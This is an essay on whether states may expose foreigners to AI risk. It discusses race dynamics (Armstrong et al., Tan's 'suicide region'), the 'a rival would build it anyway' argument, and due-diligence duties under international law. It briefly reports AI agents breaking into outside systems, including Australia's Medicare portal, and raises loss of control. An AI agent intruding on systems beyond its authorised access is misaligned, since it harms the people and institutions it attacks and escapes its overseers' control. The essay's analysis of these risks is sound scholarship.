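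Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, used law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion and found that states must sometimes treat foreigners better than their own citizens, although we usually assume that a state owes its citizens the best treatment. A state may conscript its citizens even if they live abroad, but under the traditional rule it may not conscript foreigners who live on its territory. It may dam a river to the disadvantage of its own people downstream, or let a factory's fumes damage their health and property, but it may not harm people across a border in these ways.

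When Goodin was writing, US law limited the liability of nuclear plant operators to $560 million. He said that if a meltdown at the Fermi reactor in Detroit had spread pollution to Canada, the United States could not have used that limit to reduce what Canadians were due under international law. By the same reasoning, if Congress limited what AI companies had to pay after a disaster, the limit might restrict claims by Americans but not by Kenyans.

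These examples count against the view that shared nationality makes every duty stronger. If it did, a state would have to take more care to avoid harming its citizens than to avoid harming foreigners. One explanation is that a nation is a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. A farmer who loses water to a dam also gets roads, schools and perhaps cheap electricity. The farmer across the border gets none of these, so nobody may ask her to give up her water.

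Goodin thinks mutual benefit can't explain why a state may favour its own people, because a club for mutual benefit would expel people with severe disabilities who could never contribute as much as they received. It would also have to admit migrant workers as full members, which many states refuse to do. He proposes instead that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else, and that states are a way of dividing up the work. A government looks after its own citizens for the same kind of reason that a beach has a lifeguard, which is that a hundred people swimming out to rescue one drowning man would get in each other's way.

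Making each state responsible for its own people justifies favouritism only if everyone has a competent protector. Goodin compares states to lawyers, who may argue as hard as they can for their clients only if the other side has a lawyer too. If a government can't detect a foreign AI agent in its hospitals, it is a poor protector, and officials in Washington have less excuse for ignoring those citizens. Goodin concludes that, in the world as it is, giving priority to compatriots is often wrong.

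His evidence has two other possible explanations. Perhaps a state should not let a factory poison its own citizens either, and the law was slow to stop it. Or foreigners may need stricter legal protection only because, unlike citizens, they can't vote out a government that ruins their river. But the second explanation also supports stricter limits on cross-border AI risk.

### Harm through unfair rules

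Thomas Pogge argued that even a duty not to harm requires a great deal of rich countries. In his view, they shape and enforce global rules that foreseeably and avoidably keep people in severe poverty, so they take part in harming the poor and don't merely give too little. If he is right, someone who recognises no duty of charity could still owe the poor substantial compensation.

To judge whether the present rules harm the poor, Pogge compares them with feasible alternatives that would leave fewer people in poverty. Critics question this baseline. If failing to adopt better rules counts as harm, the duty not to harm may include what is really a duty to help. Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, separately objects that even if states do cause poverty, it does not follow that their individual citizens do.

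Neither reply helps a state of origin much. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital that was working yesterday, the patients are worse off than they were, and we can see this without imagining a fairer world economy. If Steinhoff is right, the nurse in Ohio may be innocent, but her government is still responsible. The dispute over Pogge matters more for slower effects, such as rules that keep advanced chips in a few countries and leave the rest dependent on those few.

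### When protecting citizens endangers foreigners

Duties not to harm are hardest to apply when a state protects its own people from a large danger and exposes foreigners to a small one as a side effect. Suppose a disease found only in the state of origin kills one in 1,000 of its ten million people every year. An AI system could design a vaccine that would end the disease, but someone might steal the system and use it to make a weapon. The risk of theft gives everyone in the state of origin, and everyone in an exposed state of the same size, a one-in-100,000 chance of death. The vaccine would save about 10,000 citizens in the first year, while theft would cause an expected 100 deaths in each country.

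The danger to the foreigners is a side effect, whereas the government would be using them as a means if it infected them to test the vaccine. Many philosophers think harm is easier to justify as a side effect than as a means. But the danger from an AI system built purely for profit is also a side effect, so this distinction can't be enough to justify the risk.

If lives count equally wherever people live, as Singer argues, the government should go ahead, since it would save far more lives than would be lost. It should also go ahead if the disease existed only in the exposed state, though few governments would put their own citizens at risk for the sake of foreigners.

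Miller's view depends on what strict impartiality means. If it forbids every risk to a foreigner's life, the problem of paralysis returns. On a more workable reading, a state may not expose foreigners to a risk that it would refuse to impose on its own citizens for the same purpose. If the disease occurred only in the northern provinces, the government would probably accept a one-in-100,000 risk to southerners to end it, so on this reading it may accept the same risk to foreigners.

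Goodin's examples suggest that this comparison is too lenient. Northern taxpayers help pay for the south's flood defences, and the next vaccine may be for a southern disease. The foreigners have no such arrangement, so the government should offer them something comparable, such as help with their own diseases. It should also pay for better security if that would make theft less likely, because otherwise it is saving money by risking foreigners' lives.

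Calling the project "protection" is a weaker justification than it seems, because officials can describe almost any gain that way. The medicines in the earlier case, with its 1% risk, also protected people from disease. The main difference is that the risk to foreigners is a thousand times smaller here. Governments may also say they need AI to protect citizens from a rival's AI, though their own project could make that threat worse.

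### Separate weights for benefits and risks

A government that uses a single weight for foreigners' interests treats failing to help a foreigner the same as endangering one. Most of these philosophers would want a separate weight for each. They give no numbers, so those in the table are rough translations of their arguments.

| View | Foreign weight for benefits | Foreign weight for imposed risks |
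|---|---|---|
| Singer and Beitz | 1 | 1 |
| Nagel | Low, except for people in extreme need | 1 where basic rights are at stake |
| Miller | Below 1 | 1 for basic rights, which larger gains to citizens can't override |
| Those who accept only duties not to harm | 0 or close to it | 1 |
| Goodin | 1 in principle, less in practice if another state protects the person well | At least 1, since a state may impose some burdens only on citizens |

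A government that gives foreigners' gains a weight of 0 but counts their losses in full can end up with a stricter limit on risk than the world test sets. In the earlier invented project, the state of origin stood to gain 80, and the whole world would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe. The highest risk of catastrophe this government could accept is 80/10,080, or about 0.8%. That is slightly below the limit under the world test and about a twentieth of the limit under the national test. To use the national test, an official would also have to give a weight of 0 to the risks imposed on foreigners, which none of these views allows.

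## The argument that a rival would build it anyway

The national and world tests compare a project with a world in which nobody builds the system. A government can reply that someone will build it anyway. The United States, for example, could argue that if it holds back, China will build something similar and patients in Kenya will be in just as much danger.

### The argument at its strongest

Suppose an American system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and a Chinese one 10%. Suppose also that China would be 90% likely to build its system if the United States held back. The risk would then be 9% (0.9 × 10%) if the United States held back, and 5% if it built first and its lead stopped China from building at all.

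A 5% risk failed the world test in the earlier invented example. But if a rival would otherwise build the AI at a 9% risk, building first makes everyone safer, including the Kenyans. The government could then defend the project no matter how much weight it gave to foreigners.

This is a good argument if the numbers are right. With these risks, building first reduces the danger only if China is more than 50% likely to build. At 40%, holding back would leave a risk of 4%, less than the 5% from the American system. If the American system doesn't stop the Chinese one, and there is a 90% chance that China builds regardless, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14%.

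President Trump used part of the argument at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins," he said, using his new name for AI, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). He claimed that the United States led China "by a lot" and refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He wanted to win the race for what the winner would gain. He couldn't consistently argue that building first would reduce the danger, because he also repeated his view that AI safety warnings are a hoax, as Al-Monitor's *Trump at UN* (2026) reported.

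Anthropic does believe in the danger. Its scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable, used to include a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In September, Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to ensure that each new system was safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. The reported pledge had no exception for close competitors, so it is unclear what Anthropic would do if it had a close competitor.

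The US government can't excuse the risks of Anthropic's AI by arguing that OpenAI would build it anyway, because both are US companies and the government could impose the same limits on each. The argument requires a rival that the government can't regulate.

### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.

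The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Trump's remark about winning suggests an e close to 1.

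Suppose there are five teams, μ is 2, e is 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, each has a one-in-five chance of winning. A team that cuts its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point (0.01/2). Winning is worth 0.4 more to it than losing, so the expected gain is 0.002. But in the fifth of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, an expected loss of 0.002. The gain and loss are equal, so no team can do better by changing its level alone (a Nash equilibrium), even though the chance of disaster is 60%.

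With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1 (complete safety). With two teams in the same example, it is 2/2, or 1. A team that expects to win half the time has more reason to worry about its own carelessness than one that expects to win a fifth of the time.

What the teams know about each other also matters. If each knows only its own capability, weak teams cut precautions to stay in the race. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

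| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less enmity always reduces the danger, and the danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and cutting precautions brings little advantage. If μ is 4 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

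The model assumes that somebody will build the AI, but it doesn't support the claim that one more builder adds little risk. If one of the five teams in the example with no information drops out, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. If one of two teams drops out, the other has no reason to skip precautions. A government could fairly object that the remaining team might be careless or incompetent, because the model assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe if it goes slowly enough.

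The rule for the strongest team also counts against Trump's position, because a country that leads "by a lot" can take more precautions without losing its lead than one with a rival just behind it.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Tan argues that the states might not hold back even if a disaster would ruin them both, however bad the disaster would be.

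In the model, the first state to deploy AGI pays a cost, I. With probability π the system is safe and that state gains its value, V, while the other gets nothing. Otherwise both states lose D. Their expected results are:

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The difference between them is πV − I. The loss D cancels out because a state that waits suffers the same disaster if its rival deploys an unsafe system.

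Suppose π is 90%, I is 9, V is 60 and D is 900. Leading then has an expected payoff of −45 (54 − 90 − 9), and following has one of −90. Each state would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off with no system, which has a payoff of 0.

Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the suicide region. With these numbers, leading beats following once V exceeds 10 (9/0.9), but deploying is worth the risk in itself only if V exceeds 110 ((9 + 90)/0.9). Between 10 and 110, a state deploys to get ahead of its rival even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse disaster makes the region larger. If D doubles to 1,800, the lower limit stays at 10 and the upper limit rises to 210.

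Under nuclear deterrence, unlike in Tan's race, a state that holds back can expect to survive. The threat of heavier retaliation therefore gives it a stronger reason not to strike first.

This result depends on the assumptions that the disaster hits both states equally, that its probability is the same whichever state deploys, and that the winner takes everything. If the follower could get half of the value, perhaps by copying the system within months, leading would bring −72 and following −63, so each state would prefer to let the other go first. There is some reason to doubt that the winner would take everything, since Anthropic found that a Chinese model could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5.

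The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy if the first state waits. A state that waits gets the follower's −90 only if its rival deploys. If the rival also waits, deploying yields −45 and waiting yields 0, so a state that trusted its rival would wait. Tan acknowledges that the model treats the rival's acceleration as the default. An earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, a research organisation, covers states before the race has started. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues the wrong goals) exceeds the advantage of being first.

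So a government can't use the suicide region as evidence that its rival would build the system anyway, because the model starts from that premise. The model does show that fear of a rival can be enough to make two states do something neither wants.

Trust would also have to last. If the value of AGI keeps rising, it will eventually pass 110, and a state would then deploy even if it had no rival. Its rival therefore has a reason to deploy just before that point, which gives the first state a reason to deploy even earlier. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while it shows that a rival is years away, but to set off a sprint when it shows that a rival is close.

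Tan compares the race with the choice of a planner who counts both states' losses. The planner would deploy only if V exceeded 210. If the rest of the world stood to lose another 9,000, counting that loss too would mean V had to exceed 1,210 to justify the risk.

Another version of the model covers a state that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of success at 95% and its rival's at 90%, it has an extra reason to go first, worth 45 (5% of 900). That is more than the cost of 9, so it should deploy first even if the system is worth nothing to it. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The premium is larger the worse a state thinks the disaster would be, and each state can believe it is the careful one. Tan reads the public statements of Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, as examples of this belief, though they can't all be running the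 safest company.

### Is the race a choice?

A day after Trump's speech, Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature: it is the product of choices" made by the companies. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, according to his published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*.

Bengio is right that each company talks about the race as if it were only observing it. Anthropic has to predict whether OpenAI will build its next model, but OpenAI gets to decide. If each company justifies its work by pointing to the other, each is also giving the other its justification.

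However, people can choose freely and still have only bad options. When everyone in a theatre is standing, a person who sits down alone can't see the stage. The usual response to Bengio is that if one side holds back, a worse actor could gain power. If the United States paused for two years and a less careful government used the time to build a system that let it dominate its neighbours, those neighbours might wish the Americans had kept going.

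That is a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one to a short pause, because a country with an eighteen-month lead can spend a year of it on safety and still finish first. The objection doesn't apply if both sides pause. Bengio added that people should not count on the companies to slow down. He wanted governments to agree that nobody may develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, and developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train or deploy it.

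Some signs suggest that rivals can cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to create a joint standards body by September, according to The Times of Israel's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*. Arab News reported that the United States and China had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Neither step slows anyone down, but Tan's model predicts that a limited disaster will have little effect on the race unless it leads to new rules or incentives, and talks like these are one way to get them.

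Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. If a government says it can't stop because its rival won't, it helps make that excuse true by refusing to discuss a joint limit.

### The facts the argument needs

To use the argument honestly, a government would need evidence for each claim below. Much of the evidence about a rival would come from secret intelligence, so outsiders would find these claims hard to check.

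| Claim | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| The rival could build a comparable system soon | Trump says that China is far behind, and a distant rival leaves time for precautions |
| The rival would build it even if the state of origin offered to stop too | Nobody can know this without making a credible offer |
| Building first would not make the rival hurry or cut precautions | In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, competition is what makes teams cut precautions |
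| The state of origin's system would be safer | Rivals can each believe this, and OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in 2026 |
| Winning would stop the rival's system or make it harmless | Rivals may copy or steal a system, and then the world bears both risks |
| A win by the rival would be worse for the exposed states, and not only for the state of origin | This depends on what each side would do with its power, and exposed states may judge that differently |

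The argument does not show that building the system first reduces risk if the rival would not have built it, or if building first doesn't stop the rival. If the two systems are equally dangerous, the state of origin can still claim that it leaves others no worse off, but not that it protects them.

### George the chemist

Even if every claim were true, "someone else would do it" might not be a good enough reason to do something dangerous. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a case like this in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George objects to such weapons, the colleague replies that the research will go on without him, and that the man who would otherwise get the job has no such scruples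 and would pursue the research more eagerly.

If only the results matter, George should take the job, because his family would have money and the weapons would come more slowly. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions, beyond any we have for other people's. George's opposition to these weapons is also part of who he is, so he can't treat it as one more preference to weigh against a stranger's zeal.

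George's case doesn't fully apply to a government. George can refuse a job on grounds of conscience, and his family bears most of the consequences. If a government refuses to build AI for the same reason, and everyone's risk of death rises from 5% to 9% as a result, the people of Kenya have little reason to admire its integrity. Officials act for others, so they should give more weight to results than George needs to.

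But the case shows that the argument can't remove responsibility. If George designs a gas that kills a village, he can't excuse himself to the survivors by saying that another chemist would have designed it. The state of origin would likewise have to answer for a disaster caused by its own system, even if it was right to think that China's system would have been worse.

George's colleague also assumes that George would work more slowly than the other man. Taking the job does good only if he does, but his employer would then have good reason to replace him. A company that enters the race to make it safer has the same problem. It has to stay more careful than its rivals while keeping up with them, and Anthropic's revised policy suggests how hard that is.

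George had a financial reason to accept his colleague's argument, and AI researchers have a larger one. Anthropic's stock market listing turned many of its employees into millionaires and some into billionaires, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. This incentive is a reason to check the argument more carefully, though it doesn't show that the researchers are wrong.

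### Defence and bystanders

A government might argue that building AI first is self-defence if a hostile state would use AI to dominate it. But people who defend themselves may do much more to an attacker than to a bystander. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Self-Defense* (1991) that you may kill someone who is trying to kill you, but may not kill a bystander to save yourself, even if the death is only a side effect of your escape.

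Theories of just war are more permissive, because nobody could fight even a justified war without endangering civilians. They forbid soldiers to aim at civilians but allow some civilian deaths as a side effect. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected civilian losses are excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must also try to reduce the danger to civilians, even at greater risk to themselves.

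A pilot who bombs from high altitude to avoid enemy fire and hits the wrong street has moved some of the danger from himself to the people below. A government does something similar if it skips six months of safety tests to protect its lead. It reduces its own chance of losing the race by increasing the danger to everyone, including countries that aren't in the race. On Walzer's view, it should accept some risk of losing for their sake.

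A lead in a race with no clear finish is also hardly a "concrete and direct" advantage. The government could rightly answer that this standard applies to attacks, and that a state may build up its army without waiting for an invasion. But an army in its barracks doesn't expose people in Nairobi to a 5% risk of death. When preparation itself is this dangerous to outsiders, it should be subject to some of the limits we place on fighting.

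These limits don't rule out every project. If building first really cut the Kenyans' risk from 9% to 5%, the state of origin would be protecting them along with its own people. A project is harder to justify if a Chinese victory would end American dominance but leave Kenyans about as well off as an American victory would. The United States would then be defending its own position by endangering people who had little at stake in who won. International law also has a defence of necessity, but it too has strict conditions.

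### When both rivals use the argument

Suppose the United States and China each build a system with a 5% risk of catastrophe, and each says that the other would have built one anyway. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.75%, and each government can truthfully say that it added only 4.75 percentage points to the existing risk. If only the winner of the race deploys its system, the total risk is 5%, and each government can say that it added nothing. The people of Kenya would then face a 5% risk of death that the two governments caused, even though each could use this argument to deny causing it.

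In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit found the mistake in this kind of reasoning. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference to whether he died, but together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

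The exposed states can therefore ask each government whether it would stop if the other did. If either says no, its rival isn't its real reason for building. If both say yes, the danger persists only because they haven't agreed to stop, and each owes the people it endangers a serious attempt to reach an agreement.

Rivals have agreed to restrain themselves before. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and fallout from an American test in 1954 poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1963 the two governments and Britain agreed to stop atmospheric testing. France and China didn't join and tested there for years afterwards, but neither superpower responded by starting again. The agreement was easier than one on AI would be, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad and both could continue testing underground.

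## What international law requires of the state where the AI is built

No treaty limits how much danger one country's AI companies may create for people in another. Customary international law may still apply. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as binding, and it can bind states that never signed a treaty. One of these rules requires a state to prevent significant harm to other states from activities on its territory. Courts developed it in disputes about smoke, naval mines and pulp mills, so lawyers have to work out by analogy what it requires of a state that hosts an AI company such as OpenAI.

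### From a smelter to the climate

A smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the US border, sent fumes down the Columbia River valley into Washington State. Under a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and a three-member tribunal was to settle the rest, according to the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). In 1938 the tribunal awarded another $78,000 for later damage, according to InforMEA. Three years later it held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The injury had to be serious, and the evidence for it had to be "clear and convincing". The tribunal ordered the smelter to stop causing damage.

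The Trail Smelter arbitration is a weaker precedent than it looks. Canada had accepted responsibility in the convention, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a state is responsible for harm caused by a private company. The evidence was also unusually good, since automatic recorders measured sulphur dioxide on both sides of the border. Even so, the tribunal considered its data inadequate and got more than two extra years to reach a final decision.

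In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines. But that control made it hard for Britain to collect direct evidence, so the Court allowed Britain to rely on inference. A state exposed to risks from an American AI system would also need to rely on inference, since most of the evidence about what American officials knew of the system is in the United States.

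The pulp mills case began when Uruguay authorised two mills on a river it shares with Argentina. A treaty required Uruguay to notify a joint river commission first. In 2010 the Court held that Uruguay had broken this duty, but that Argentina had not proved that the mill in operation had caused unlawful pollution. The mill stayed open, and Argentina received no compensation. The Court also held that general international law requires a state to assess an industrial project's environmental impact if the project may cause significant harm across a border.

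In 2023, after a campaign by Pacific island students that Vanuatu's government took up, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about greenhouse gas emissions. Some governments argued that the duty to prevent harm covered only direct cross-border damage, not a global process with countless sources. In July 2025 the Court, which included an American and a Chinese judge, unanimously held that the duty does apply to the climate. States owe this duty to the international community as a whole, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, so a state can complain of a breach even if it is not a direct victim.

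The opinion makes it harder to argue that AI risk is too diffuse for the duty to cover. But it was about the environment, and the Court said it could not anticipate laws that nobody had yet made. A government could accept the whole opinion and still deny that the duty covers an AI agent that steals files.

### Due diligence and private companies

The duty to prevent harm is a duty of due diligence. A state must take the precautions its knowledge and means allow, but it doesn't have to guarantee that no harm occurs. The International Law Commission describes the standard as the care expected of "a good Government", and expects more from states with more money and expertise. The required care also rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, according to a University of Auckland account of the climate opinion. The United States, with its own technical agencies and most of the leading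 companies, therefore has to do more than a small state that rents land to a data centre.

After the American Civil War, Britain argued before a tribunal that it had done everything its own laws allowed. Confederate agents had arranged for an English shipyard to build the warship *Alabama*, which attacked Union merchant ships although Britain was neutral. Britain claimed that it owed only "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns", while the United States argued for diligence in proportion to the danger and to the strength of the state. The tribunal leaned towards the American view and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend laws that were too weak. By that reasoning, the US government can't excuse poor supervision of AI companies by pointing out that Congress never passed a law on it.

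A state can break this duty even if a private company caused the damage. In November 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice found that the initial attack was not Iran's act, because the militants were not acting for the state, but that Iran was still responsible for failing to protect the embassy. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, the occupation became Iran's act.

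In international law, attribution means treating a person's act as a state's act. A company's act counts as the state's if, for example, the company was following the government's instructions. There is no evidence that American officials told OpenAI's agent to break into Australia's Medicare portal, so the break-in was probably not an American act in law. To hold the United States responsible, Australia would have to show that it had failed to supervise OpenAI with due care. By contrast, if an American intelligence agency used Mythos 5 to break into a foreign network, that would be an act of the United States.

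In 1986, after chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, Switzerland accepted responsibility for not regulating the industry carefully enough. The International Court of Justice's climate opinion treats companies' emissions in a similar way, in passages quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025).

### The steps for a training project

The International Law Commission turned the general duty into a procedure in its 2001 articles on prevention. Suppose for now that the articles cover AI, and that an American company plans to train a model it expects to be better than Astra at finding software flaws.

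The company would need the government's permission before it started, and again before any major change. The company could assess the risk itself, but the government would have to appoint a body to evaluate the assessment and would be responsible for that body's conclusions. The assessment would have to cover harm to people and property abroad, not only threats to American networks.

Nobody can fully assess a model before it exists. The articles allow for this, because they apply as long as an activity continues. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. For AI, this suggests one assessment before training, another before the company's own staff and agents use the model, and a third before release. The White House's voluntary pre-release review would have come too late to prevent the Medicare break-in, because the agent that broke in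 was an internal model.

If the assessment showed a risk of significant harm abroad, the United States would have to notify the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information behind the assessment. For a model like this one, that might mean notifying nearly every state. The United States would then have to wait up to six months for their replies before authorising the project, which is a long time in an industry that replaces its models every few months.

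Warning other states about a risk can also help attackers. The articles let a state withhold information vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets, but it must still share as much as it can, including the general nature of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. The United States could therefore keep a working method of attack secret, but it should still warn other governments that attacks on hospital networks are about to become easier.

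Any affected state could then ask for consultations, which both sides must conduct in good faith. If the talks failed, the United States could go ahead without that state's agreement but would still have to take its interests into account.

A state that received no notice could start the process itself by giving documented reasons for concern. Australia, for example, could cite the break-ins at its government websites. The United States would then have to notify Australia or explain in writing why no notice was due. If the explanation didn't satisfy Australia, it could demand consultations, during which it could ask the United States to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the project for a reasonable period. Of all the steps, this request comes closest to letting an exposed state pause a foreign AI project.

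### Balancing interests under Article 10

The consultations are supposed to produce an "equitable balance of interests". Article 10 lists factors for the two sides to consider, and they may add others.

| Factor in Article 10 | How it might apply to the training project |
|---|---|
| The degree of risk, and the means of preventing or repairing the harm | Safeguards and limits on access can reduce misuse, but nobody can repair a disaster that kills millions |
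| The project's importance to the state of origin, compared with the potential harm to the other state | Income, medicines and better cyber defence, compared with attacks on foreign hospitals |
| The risk to the environment, and the means of preventing or repairing the damage | Probably minor beside the danger to people |
| Each side's willingness to pay for prevention | An exposed state might help to pay for extra tests |
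| Whether the project can bear the cost of prevention, and whether there are alternatives | A less capable model might provide most of the benefit |
| The standards that the exposed state applies to similar activities | Australia had no law on reporting AI incidents in 2026, so it was in a weak position to demand one from Washington |

The second factor compares one state's gains with another's losses, which the national test does not do. In the invented project described earlier, the state of origin stood to gain 80, and other countries stood to lose 9,600 in a catastrophe. At a 5% risk, the expected gain is 76 (0.95 × 80) and the expected loss abroad is 480 (0.05 × 9,600). The expected gain and loss are equal at a risk of about 0.8%, slightly below the cutoff under the world test.

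The International Law Commission gave the factors in Article 10 no weights or order of priority, so a government could argue that jobs at home matter most, while an exposed state could argue that lives do. Some governments worried that this balancing would weaken the duty of due diligence. According to the Commission's record, the official who led the drafting replied that it only defined the duty in a mutually acceptable way. His reply fits the text, because Article 10 guides the choice of precautions, and a separate article still requires the state of origin to prevent significant harm or minimise the risk.

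The Commission's comment on the fifth factor is more troubling. It says that prevention should not cost so much that the activity stops being economically viable. This is sensible for a paper mill that might kill some fish, but if a company can't make an AI system reasonably safe without losing money on it, and the possible harm is a pandemic, the exposed states have good reason to want the project stopped.

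### Gaps in the law

The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to exclude damage from economic and monetary policy. It gave the example of a weapons stockpile, where the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war.

Under this limit, a criminal who uses an American model to attack a hospital is like the soldier who fires the weapon, so the articles probably don't cover the danger he creates. An agent that breaks into the hospital's computers on its own is more like the accidental explosion. Patients could die, which would count as physical harm, but the Commission also required the activity itself to have a physical quality. Lawyers could argue that running a data centre full of chips meets that requirement, though the harm would come from the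 software.

Exposed states could rely on customary law instead of the articles. Under the Corfu Channel judgment, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States", and such acts need not be physical. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including American and Chinese experts, agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts. But the group called this a voluntary norm, and the United States has since said it does not see enough state practice to show that due diligence is a binding general duty in cyberspace.

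Uncertainty about the risk is less of an obstacle. The articles cover unlikely disasters, and the test is what a properly informed observer would have known, so a state can't escape its obligations by avoiding the evidence. After OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber danger, American officials could hardly call a major attack with it unforeseeable. They could argue more plausibly that a loss of control was unforeseeable, because experts disagree about how likely it is and the articles don't specify a minimum probability.

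The need to prove causation is harder to overcome. A state seeking compensation must show a clear link between the breach and its loss. Investigators might be able to use OpenAI's records to prove which agent entered a website, but after a pandemic they would have to show that the attacker had used a particular model, that he would have failed without it, and that better supervision would have stopped him.

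A state can break its duties to assess and notify even if no harm is proved. A court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify, although Argentina could not prove unlawful pollution. An exposed state could therefore complain about a reckless AI project before anyone was hurt. But it might gain little, since Argentina got only a declaration that Uruguay had broken its procedural duty.

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has none in force. The International Law Commission proposed that either side could demand a fact-finding commission, with one member from each side and a neutral chair. Both sides would have to consider its report in good faith, but it could not order either of them to act.

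The General Assembly could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI. No single state can veto such a request, and 132 states sponsored the request on climate change. An advisory opinion doesn't bind anyone, though it is strong evidence of what binding law requires.

The articles are only a draft. The General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and states never made them a treaty. Some of their content still binds states as customary international law. In a 2015 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state whose assessment confirms a risk of significant cross-border harm must notify and consult the other state where this is needed to find suitable precautions. The articles' six-month wait and right to ask for a suspension have much less support as custom.

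### Does the right to life already require regulation?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI that could cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They consider it a general principle of international law that now covers threats to humanity's survival.

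The right to life in human rights law forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from some threats by others, including private companies. Druzin and colleagues conclude from this that states must regulate AI developers even though nobody knows the probability of extinction, and that AI's benefits don't justify waiting. This argument would avoid the dispute about physical consequences, because the right to life protects people however the threat reaches them.

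The climate opinion gives this some support. The ICJ accepted that climate change may affect people's right to life, according to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*. The European Court of Human Rights went further in January 2025. It held that Italy had violated the right to life of residents near Naples by doing too little about the illegal dumping and burning of toxic waste, although scientists could not say exactly how the pollution had affected each resident.

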